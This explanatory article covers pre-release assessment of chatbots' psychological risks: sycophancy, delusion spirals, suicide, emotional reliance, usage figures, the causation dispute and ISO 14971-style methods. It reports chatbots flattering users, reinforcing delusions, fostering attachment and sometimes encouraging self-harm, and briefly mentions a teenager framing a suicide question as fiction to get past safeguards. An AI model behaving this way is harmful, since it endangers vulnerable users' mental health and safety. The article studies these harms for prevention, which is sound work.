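# Psychological risk assessment of chatbots before release

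## What is a psychological risk assessment of a chatbot?

A psychological risk assessment of a chatbot is a structured judgement, made before release, of how the chatbot could damage its users' mental health, how likely and severe that damage is, and what would reduce it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Character.AI run on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text. People use them for many purposes, from getting help with homework to discussing suicidal thoughts. An assessment can cover a new product, a new model in an existing product, or a single feature.

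One such feature is memory, which lets a chatbot draw on a user's earlier conversations and spares most people some repetition. An assessor would ask how it affects a user with paranoid beliefs. Kumari and Otermans (2026) write in *Chatbot psychosis* that a chatbot that brings up personal details and past conversations can give the false impression that it understands the user and shares their beliefs. The user may then become more convinced of those beliefs and may develop "ideas of reference", in which a person takes ordinary events as messages meant for them. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe the case of James, a New York tech worker with no psychiatric history, who came to believe over twelve weeks of conversation that he was on a mission to save the world. During those weeks, OpenAI introduced memory across chats in ChatGPT, and James formed a further belief when he encountered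 it.

One case cannot show that the memory feature caused the harm, and memory might also help. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's safety systems lead, told Platformer in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* that context from past conversations could give the model a better sense of how and why a person is struggling. An assessor could test whether memory harms or helps by running the same conversation with memory on and off, using a second language model to play a user who thinks their neighbours are spying on them.

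Before release, the new version has not harmed anyone, so the assessor has to look for hazards, which are properties of the product or its use that could lead to harm. In the Microsoft study *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) chose eight behaviours to treat as hazards, including claiming to have emotions, presenting the chatbot as a substitute for human company, and promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence. All eight are visible in the text of a reply, but whether they hurt anyone depends on who is reading and how often they recur, which the reply does not show. The researchers also acknowledge that choosing which behaviours to watch is partly a value judgement. No measurement can settle, for example, how much affection from a chatbot is too much.

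The practice is young. In 2025, *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* reported that the field had no systematic way to identify psychological risks before deployment. A year later, Akpinar and colleagues counted pre-release testing among the comparatively well-studied parts of the subject and considered monitoring after release weaker. These judgements could both be fair. Researchers have published many tests, but a test score is only one part of an assessment. Assessors must also estimate how likely and severe the risks are and recommend what to do about them.

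### How a chatbot is made and changed

Developers begin with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue a passage, and post-training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this worked for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's personality.

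Several psychologically important behaviours seem to enter along this route without anyone intending them. In a review of delusions linked to chatbots, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, separate three of them:

- Models mirror a user's wording and sentence structure, probably because pre-training rewards text that fits what came before.
- They are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to please or agree with the user at the cost of truth or the user's interest. Researchers suspect that training on human feedback encodes it, since people often prefer agreement.
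- They elaborate on the user's own ideas and history, and they never get tired or irritated as a human listener would.

The review hypothesises that the three behaviours combine into an "amplification spiral". The behaviours have different sources, which matters to an assessor because fixing one may not change the others.

Two more layers sit on top of the trained model. The first is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places before the conversation and can change within hours. When OpenAI found its April 2025 update too sycophantic, it edited the system prompt late on a Sunday to reduce the problem. The full return to the earlier model began on Monday and took about 24 hours. The outer layer is the consumer app, which includes memory, crisis messages and rules for which model answers.

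A change at any of these levels can alter how the chatbot treats a distressed person. In the first year after launching GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates focused on personality and helpfulness. Each combined many small adjustments that staff had tested separately. OpenAI's early view of the April 2025 update was that changes that had looked beneficial individually may together have made the model sycophantic. An assessment done at launch therefore goes out of date, and testing each component separately does not replace testing the finished version.

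Because of these layers, test results can also depend on where a tester connects. Most outside evaluators use the API, the interface software developers use to send text to a model and get text back, while ordinary users open the consumer app. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), ChatGPT had gained wider access to crisis hotlines, reminders to take breaks in long sessions, and a mechanism that moves sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. A test of one model through the API can miss all of these safeguards and make the product look worse than it is. It can also make the product look better than it is, because the API does not by itself supply months of remembered conversation. An API result is evidence about the model, but testers still need to check whether it holds in the app.

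### Filters, misuse tests and therapy products

A content filter checks messages or replies for forbidden material, such as instructions for suicide. This is useful, but it misses most of the psychological problem. In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user writes that aircraft are targeting him and stealing his thoughts. His message contains nothing forbidden, and a reply agreeing with him might not either. But that reply would be delusion reinforcement, which means confirming or elaborating a false and fixed belief instead of gently questioning it. The problem also tends to build up over a conversation, and a filter that judges each reply alone can't detect that pattern. When Akpinar and colleagues ran their detectors on a set of long conversations involving delusions, the flagged behaviours clustered in the same replies and persisted from one turn to the next far more than expected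 by chance.

Tests for catastrophic misuse measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, so the tester plays an adversary and success is easy to define. In a psychological assessment, the user is the person at risk and usually has no harmful intent. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that the safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harms by a malicious user, although it also tested answers on suicide and health. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the company had removed "mass manipulation" from its framework for severe risks that April. That category was arguably the closest in the framework to a psychological risk, but manipulating the public is quite different from one lonely person growing attached to a chatbot.

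Approving a therapy product involves judging both whether it works and whether it is safe, and medical device rules may apply. In his column *Chatbot Safety*, Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, distinguishes general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude from Ash, Therabot and Flourish, which exist only for psychological support. A therapy product can be held to the standards of the therapy it offers. For example, *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) tests chatbots as counsellors for alcohol use disorder, using an established counselling method that has its own measures of whether the counsellor follows it. A general-purpose chatbot promises no treatment, so there is no such standard to hold it to, but people still use it for support. Insel cites a study by the research organisation RAND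 in which 13.1% of young people, and 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21, had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. A company therefore needs to consider its chatbot's psychological risks even if it does not call the product therapy.

### How many people are involved

The best-known figures come from OpenAI, which in October 2025 estimated what percentage of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of serious psychological trouble. The table converts these percentages into numbers of people, first using the 800 million weekly users that Platformer used at the time, then the 1.2 billion in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

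| Sign in a given week | Share of users | At 800 million | At 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column uses the 2025 percentages, which may no longer hold. One person can show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once.

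OpenAI produced the percentages by writing detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like and estimating how often such conversations occur in real traffic. It called the results an initial analysis that might change materially. The main difficulty is that these conversations are rare, so even a small share of false alarms can distort the estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It would find 630 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, for an apparent rate of 0.16%, more than double the true rate of 0.07%. Human reviewers can check a sample and correct for this, but OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates, so readers cannot judge how accurate the published figures are.

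A detector can also miss people at risk, because it can only analyze what they type, and Insel points out that most people who die by suicide deny any intent when a clinician asks. The number of users is uncertain too. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) draws on a 2025 study by OpenAI-affiliated and academic researchers, which counted logged-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie, so one person could be counted several times. It is unclear whether the current total was counted the same way. The figures in the table are best read as orders of magnitude.

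OpenAI's figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because mental illness is common with or without chatbots. Platformer cites an estimate by the National Alliance on Mental Illness that it affects almost one American in four in any given year, so any product with a billion users will have many users with such conditions. Kumari and Otermans note that no epidemiological study of chatbot-related psychosis exists. One rough comparison comes from an analysis, cited by Augustin and colleagues, of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It found severe potential for distorting the user's sense of reality in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Because that analysis counted conversations and examined the exchanges between user and chatbot, its rate can't be compared directly with OpenAI's.

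The numbers do show how many people could be affected if a chatbot makes mistakes. If it badly mishandled one in a hundred of the 1.8 million people with signs of suicidal planning, that would be 18,000 people a week. Because such cases are a small share of all use, problems are also easy to miss in an ordinary product trial. At OpenAI's rate, only about 70 of 100,000 users trying a new version would show possible psychosis or mania in a given week, too few to noticeably change the average thumbs-up rating. OpenAI says that for this reason it does not rely on real-world measurements alone. Before deployment, it also runs tests on conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong, so the error rates in those tests are far from typical of everyday use.

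### Who can carry one out

The developer has the most information, including the unreleased model, the reward signals, the system prompt, and users' conversations with the previous version. Insel reports that Slingshot, the company behind Ash, screened 20,000 real conversations and flagged 800 as high risk for suicide or self-harm. Its existing safety classifier had caught 456 of those. Clinicians reviewed the rest and found 80 high-risk conversations that the classifier had missed, though Ash had given an appropriate crisis response in 77 of them. No outsider could have run that check without the company's data. Even so, Slingshot does not know whether its screening missed other cases or what happened to the users afterwards. Akpinar and colleagues make the same point about usage data in general, which records what the chatbot wrote but not the outcome for the user.

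Clinicians hired by a developer can make judgments that engineers cannot, but they usually work on material the company selects. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its October 2025 changes by writing ideal responses, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses, and their agreement on whether a response was desirable ranged from 71% to 77%. This limits any assessment, because two qualified people would score the same reply differently roughly a quarter of the time.

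Independent evaluators choose their own questions and can publish unwelcome answers. But they usually begin testing after release, unless the developer grants early access, and they see only the chatbot's inputs and outputs. Sometimes they obtain users' own records. Augustin and colleagues describe a study of 391,562 messages from just 19 people, which gives a lot of detail about how delusional conversations develop but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

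An auditor could examine the developer's test results and the decisions based on them, as far as a contract or a law gives access to the files. A regulator could demand the same records from several companies and compare them, if it has the legal power and knows what to ask for. Kumari and Otermans find that current AI rules mainly cover data protection, bias and content safety, and contain little on the risks of long or emotionally intense use.

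## Which harms are assessed, and do chatbots cause them?

Five harms come up repeatedly in research on chatbots: encouraging or failing to interrupt suicide and self-harm, reinforcing delusions or mania, emotional reliance and isolation, worsening eating disorders, and harms particular to minors. The evidence for them is very uneven. Researchers have studied hundreds of thousands of messages from people who became delusional and have run several large trials on loneliness, but they know very little about how chatbots affect eating disorders.

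### Suicide and self-harm

The most obvious failure is a reply that encourages suicide or explains a method. Moore, Anthis and colleagues looked for such replies in 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm (*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, 2026). Augustin and colleagues describe the same messages. Software picked out messages that might express suicidal thoughts, and two researchers read each one and confirmed 69. In the replies that followed, the chatbot acknowledged the person's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. These people donated their logs because something had gone badly wrong, and most of the chats were with GPT-4o, so the rates don't show how often chatbots fail in general.

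A chatbot can also do harm without giving any reply of that kind. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend found on her laptop nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her parents, her friend and her human therapist had not known she was suicidal. Her mother believes the chatbot kept Sophie from opening up to anyone else.

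No one can know what Rottenberg would have done without ChatGPT, but one experiment gives some support to the general idea. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 592 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic AI or a neutral one. Those who got the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). They also expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (d = 0.18). Here d is the gap between the two groups in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. The participants discussed ordinary dilemmas, so the effect on someone who is suicidal could be larger, smaller or absent.

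Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained in assessing suicide risk. An assessor who only checks that the chatbot gives a hotline number would not find out whether it helps the user reach such a person.

### Delusions and mania

Delusion reinforcement works as a loop. A user offers an odd idea, the chatbot agrees and adds detail, and the user comes back more convinced. The user then states the idea more strongly, and the chatbot agrees more strongly, partly because models mirror what users write.

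Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to measure this loop in the logs of the same 19 people. Software labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message raises the odds that later messages are delusional, and this effect fades with each turn. An effect that starts at strength β shrinks to βe^(−λt) after t turns, so it halves every (ln 2)/λ turns. They measured strength in log-odds, where adding 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

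| Influence | Starting strength (β) | Turns until half has faded | Average push across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message very strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect nearly disappears after a couple of turns. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker and lasts longer. The largest average effect, roughly a tripling of the odds, comes from the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier replies. A chatbot that handles the first delusional message well may still be unable to recover once it has given a bad reply, so Mehta and colleagues argue that evaluators should test recovery separately.

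The same loop probably worsens mania, a state of elevated mood with racing ideas and little need for sleep. A chatbot is available all night and can expand any plan. Moore and colleagues found that 37.5% of chatbot messages in their logs attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, including one that compared an insight to intellectual property worth billions.

Researchers can also look for the loop in simulation. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, built simulated users from the posts of 1,166 people who wrote often in Reddit forums about paranoia, hallucinations and similar experiences. Delusion-related language rose over 34 turns with GPT-5 and two small open models. It stayed level or fell when the simulated users were based on people who wrote about cooking or engineering. Telling the chatbot how delusional the user's current language was reduced the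 rise substantially. But a language model also wrote the user's messages, and its language may drift toward whatever it reads, so the experiment is better evidence of how chatbots write in such conversations than of what happens to patients.

### Emotional reliance and isolation

People can become attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this by adjusting the internal activations of Llama, an open model, to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. The relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated emotion and claimed lived experience. Each of the 2,028 UK adults in the study talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

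At the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. But participants' sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists also see in addiction. The researchers estimated that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 who talk to a relationship-seeking AI instead of a colder one. The effect was strongest at moderate warmth, while very high warmth put people off.

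A chatbot can also isolate people who aren't attached to it. Someone who asks ChatGPT rather than their mother for a recipe misses a small exchange with her. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied ChatGPT users who mostly wanted help with practical tasks. When they gave up AI for two weeks, some described taking such questions to family, friends and colleagues. A sycophantic chatbot may also make other people seem less rewarding by comparison, because friends disagree, get bored and have problems of their own.

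Emotional use is concentrated in a small group of users. OpenAI researchers used automated classifiers to look for signs such as loneliness or dependence in the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most users rarely or never triggered the classifiers, but a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations.

### Eating disorders

A harmful request related to an eating disorder can look like an ordinary one. A strict meal plan may help one user and make another more ill, and the chatbot may have no way to tell them apart. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's language model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The model sometimes answered with disturbing, detailed guidance.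 In 2025 Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford lab that tested GPT-5, said it gave advice suited to specific conditions, including eating disorders, but could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

There is hardly any evidence about what happens to users afterwards. The large trials in this section measured loneliness, mood, social contact and attachment, but not eating.

### Minors

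Many young people use chatbots for support. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. Moore and colleagues cite another in which 52% of US teenagers regularly used AI for companionship. The deaths of Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, and Adam Raine, aged 16, made chatbot safety for minors a public issue.

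Any harm to children probably arises through the same mechanisms as in adults, with some aggravating factors. A fourteen-year-old has less experience of relationships by which to judge a chatbot that professes love, and depends on parents who may never see the conversation. We don't know whether these factors make the average effect larger than in adults. Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, and the average age in the joint trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was about 40, so applying those results to children is guesswork.

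### What people who report harm describe

Journalists and clinicians were the first to notice possible harms. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died (Hill and Valentino-DeVries). A review of psychiatrists' case notes, cited by Moore and colleagues, found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed.

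*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports submitted between August 2025 and February 2026 to the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Only 95 were first-hand, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. Two clinicians read each report and marked each feature on a list as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third rater settled disagreements.

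Delusions were judged to be present in 102 reports (55.1%), and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Social isolation appeared in 56.8% of all reports, relationship breakdown in 33.0%, hospital admission in 21.1% and job loss in 16.8%. Four second-hand reports described a death by suicide. Only 13 reports concerned someone under 18, and only two mentioned an eating disorder. These low counts may reflect who finds this support group more than how common such cases are.

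These accounts help identify what can go wrong. They can't show how common the harms are, because people chose to come forward and nobody knows how many others had similar experiences or how many used chatbots heavily without trouble. They also can't show that chatbots caused the harms, because the people filling in the form already believed a chatbot was involved, no one verified their accounts, and there was no comparison group. The clinicians who coded the reports agreed only moderately on whether delusions were present (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Isolation appeared in 84.4% of second-hand reports and 30.5% of first-hand ones, perhaps because relatives notice more, or because they write in about worse cases.

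### The OpenAI and MIT study

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked papers that tried to measure effects on ordinary users. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to analyse more than 3 million conversations, including those of the heavy voice users described above. They also surveyed 4,076 users through a pop-up in ChatGPT, of whom 1,743 were heavy users of voice mode and the rest came from a random sample of voice users. The heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be distressed when it changed, though few in either group considered it a friend. People chose whether to answer, and a single survey can't show whether the heavy use or the attachment came first.

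*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice). Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use.

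The differences between the assigned groups were small. On a loneliness scale of 1 to 4, the regression coefficients compared with text were −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging voice. Voice users were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose their topics (0.03) but less dependent (−0.06). The researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which can bias these estimates because the assignment itself affected that time. People assigned the engaging voice spent 6.16 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 4.35 for people assigned text.

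The result that drew the most attention was that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it at the end of the month. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not randomise how long people used it. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which rules out the explanation that heavier users were simply lonelier to begin with. But events during the month could still have affected both loneliness and use. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might feel lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

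Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it also cannot show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than using no chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly on average, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study. If those who felt worst were more likely to quit, the results would make the effects look better than they were.

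### Later trials, and evidence of benefit

Three later trials randomised things that the OpenAI and MIT trial could not separate.

| Trial | Comparison | Length | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, 2,028 people | Relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI | 4 weeks | Sadness when conversations end: +6.0 points out of 100. Emotional health: 0.00 standard deviations (SD). Social health: +0.04 SD, not significant |
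| Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people | Sycophantic and neutral AI | 3 weeks | Satisfaction with real social contact: 0.20 SD lower. Time spent with others: no significant change |
| Zhao and colleagues, 625 people | Two weeks without AI and one day without AI | 2 weeks | Loneliness: 0.10 SD lower, and 0.16 SD lower two weeks afterwards. Mood and wider wellbeing: no significant change |

Kirk and colleagues' estimate for emotional health is precise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. So for the average adult, a month of brief daily chats with a warm AI instead of a cold one makes practically no difference to depression, anxiety or wellbeing. The warm AI does raise attachment, and attachment without any benefit does not seem like a good sign.

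Zhao and colleagues come closest to comparing chatbot use with no chatbot use. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the two-week group met more people in person and felt less lonely than the one-day group. Their working hours did not change significantly. The effect is small, and the study has weaknesses: participants knew which group they were in, all of them had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and more of the two-week group than the one-day group finished (85.9% against 74.3%), though adjusting for this gave similar results. The effect was larger for people who had held an account for longer, but not for people who used AI for more hours a day, which does not fit well with the idea that heavy use causes the harm.

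The evidence for longer periods is only observational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intensive use spent less time with others in person and had slightly lower wellbeing. But the researchers measured use, time with others and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so the lower wellbeing could have come first.

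Several studies found no effect or a benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for three weeks ended up no lonelier than people who played word games. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a trial at several institutions in which loneliness fell over the semester for all students, and fell faster for those who used an AI designed to support wellbeing. Moore and colleagues cite a trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved significantly more with a therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list did. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, companion chatbots relieve loneliness in the short run more than watching YouTube or journaling, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, though, texting a human peer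 every day worked better than texting a chatbot.

The clearest benefits outside the laboratory come from products built for support, so they may not carry over to a general-purpose chatbot. But they mean an assessor should count the help a product gives as well as the harm. A chatbot that refuses every emotional conversation would avoid some of the hazards but leave many lonely people without support.

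None of these trials could have detected the severe harms. At OpenAI's estimated rate, one or two of Kirk and colleagues' 2,028 participants would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

### The dispute over causation

One reasonable argument is that chatbots are being blamed for crises that would have happened anyway. Vulnerable people may be more likely to seek them out. In the reports Morrin and colleagues analysed, 54.7% of those writing about themselves mentioned an existing psychiatric diagnosis. Phang and colleagues found that participants who were lonelier at the start of their trial had more emotional conversations with ChatGPT. Delusions have also long featured the technology of the day. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 psychiatric paper about patients who believed an "influencing machine" was controlling them through invisible wires. On this view, ChatGPT supplies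 the content of a delusion, as radio and television once did, but doesn't cause the illness.

The usual reply is that a product can worsen a crisis it did not start. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking, and most of these people never become seriously ill. Mehta and colleagues distinguish clinical delusions by how much they preoccupy the person, how firmly the person holds them and how much distress they cause. Unlike a radio, a chatbot can discuss the belief for eight hours, supply new evidence for it and bring it up again the next day, any of which could plausibly increase preoccupation and conviction. Similarly, a suicidal person may already be in despair, but a chatbot can provide a method or delay the moment when someone else finds out.

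This reply seems right, but it needs evidence that the person would have done better with a different response, which is hard to show. Mehta and colleagues point out that flatly contradicting a delusion often doesn't work either. A log in which the chatbot repeatedly agrees with the person therefore doesn't prove that disagreement would have helped.

Mehta and colleagues' statistical model is the best attempt so far to use real conversations to test whether chatbots cause harm. When they removed the chatbot's influence on the user, the model fitted the data much worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with three degrees of freedom). The chatbot's past messages therefore help to predict the user's next message beyond what the user's own past messages predict. Researchers call this Granger causality. It is weaker than ordinary causality, because something unmeasured can affect both the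 user's messages and the chatbot's. Suppose a user is becoming manic over several nights without sleep. Their messages get wilder and the chatbot mirrors them. The labels record only whether a message endorses a delusion, not how ill the person is, so the chatbot's replies might carry information about the user's state that the user's own labels miss. The chatbot would then appear to influence the user even if it had no effect. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured factors could explain their result.

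A company deciding whether to release an update needs to know whether vulnerable people will do worse with the new version than with the old one. Both versions will reach the same people, so the origin of the illness matters less to this decision than this dispute suggests.

### What evidence would separate the explanations

A company could test whether its chatbot causes harm by giving a safer version to a random half of users a few weeks before the rest. Nobody would get anything worse than the current product, whereas deliberately giving people prone to delusions a chatbot that agrees with them would be unethical. With 10 million users in each half, about 7,000 people per half would show signs of psychosis or mania each week at OpenAI's rate, enough to detect quite small differences. But a safer model might change what people type without changing their mental health, so the company would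 also need follow-up surveys or, with consent, medical records.

Health services could compare hospital admissions for delusions with the dates of model releases. If sycophancy makes people worse, admissions should rise after a sycophantic update and fall after its withdrawal, but if chatbots only attract people who are already in crisis, admissions should change little. In Morrin and colleagues' reports, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025, and ChatGPT received a sycophantic update and a new memory feature at the start of that period. The timing is suggestive, but use of ChatGPT was growing quickly, and the survey opened that August, when those months were fresh in people's minds.

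Medical records and chat logs together would show whether, in individual cases, the sleeplessness and strange beliefs came before or after the long conversations. Researchers could also repeat Zhao and colleagues' experiment with people who rely on a chatbot emotionally, under clinical supervision because some might get worse when they lose it. Most of this depends on data that only the companies hold. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised records of harmful incidents with independent researchers and public health authorities, including borderline cases in which someone's use looked worrying but no harm followed. Researchers need those cases to tell which warning signs predict a crisis.

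## What would an assessment modelled on medicine and safety engineering involve?

Before a company sells an insulin pump or a heart monitor, it has to work out how the device could hurt someone. The main standard for this is ISO 14971, which defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. The third edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), covers software, and companies can also use its process for products that are not medical devices.

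For a chatbot, the procedure would have eight steps. The developer would state the intended and foreseeable uses, describe the users, list the hazards, rate each one, choose controls, test the chatbot with people, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitor the chatbot after release.

Regulators and researchers have tried parts of this. At a US Food and Drug Administration meeting on generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025, an agency staff member recommended applying ISO 14971 to AI therapy products and named missed crises, misread symptoms and inadequate therapeutic content as possible hazards (*Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025). *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation* describes a study that rated how severely unsafe chatbot answers could hurt patients, but not how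 likely the harm was. No developer appears to have published a complete assessment of this kind for a general-purpose chatbot.

### Uses and users

The developer first writes down what the product is for. Under ISO 14971 it must also document "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. Someone who asks a homework chatbot whether life is worth living is misusing it in this sense, which implies no blame. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, surveys have found that 24% to 48.7% of users turn to language models for mental health, so a developer could hardly call this use unforeseeable.

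A related standard, IEC 62366-1, covers usability engineering, the study of how people operate a device and where they go wrong. It distinguishes use error from abnormal use. In a use error, what the user does or fails to do leads to a result that the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect. For example, a user might wait for help that isn't coming because they believe a human is reading the conversation. Abnormal use is deliberate and beyond what the interface design can reasonably prevent. But van Vroonhoven, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, points out that some abnormal use is foreseeable and that the manufacturer still has to consider it. For example, a teenager who says a question about suicide is for a short story is deliberately getting around a safeguard in a way that is easy to predict.

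The description of users needs to cover more than age and language, because the same fault can affect users very differently. *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices* gives the example of a malfunctioning insulin pump. An experienced patient with stable blood sugar may cope, while a newly diagnosed one may not. Similarly, extravagant praise for a business idea is harmless to most people but could be dangerous to someone who hasn't slept for three nights. The assessor therefore writes separate profiles for people who are suicidal, delusional, manic, isolated, recovering from an eating disorder or very young. Companies often don't know which of their users fit these profiles, so they should assume that people from each group will use the product unless they have an effective way to keep that group out.

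### Finding the hazards

An assessment can look for hazards in reports of past harm. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* began with 18 reported cases, three for each of six conditions. The researchers used a language model to describe what the chatbot had done in each case and what followed, then varied the person's age, sex and income to produce 2,160 scenarios. This method keeps an assessment close to reported events, but it will miss a hazard that comes with a new feature and has not yet hurt anyone.

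Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can find some of those. A team goes through a product part by part, asks how each part could fail, and usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a priority number. If a memory system mixes up two users' histories, the team might score it 7 for severity, 2 for frequency and 8 for difficulty of detection, giving a priority number of 112. The number helps sort a long list, but it can mislead. A rare failure that kills people and is fairly easy to spot (10 × 2 × 3) scores 60, the same as a mild annoyance that happens constantly (3 × 10 × 2).

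Hospitals use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on automated software. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes a team that scored the risks of a treatment planning tool twice, once with manual checks alone and once with an automatic check added. The average and maximum risk scores were lower with the automatic check. A chatbot developer could compare safeguards in the same way. Nair, Court and colleagues note in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2026) that the method takes a lot of time and depends on the experience of the people doing it.

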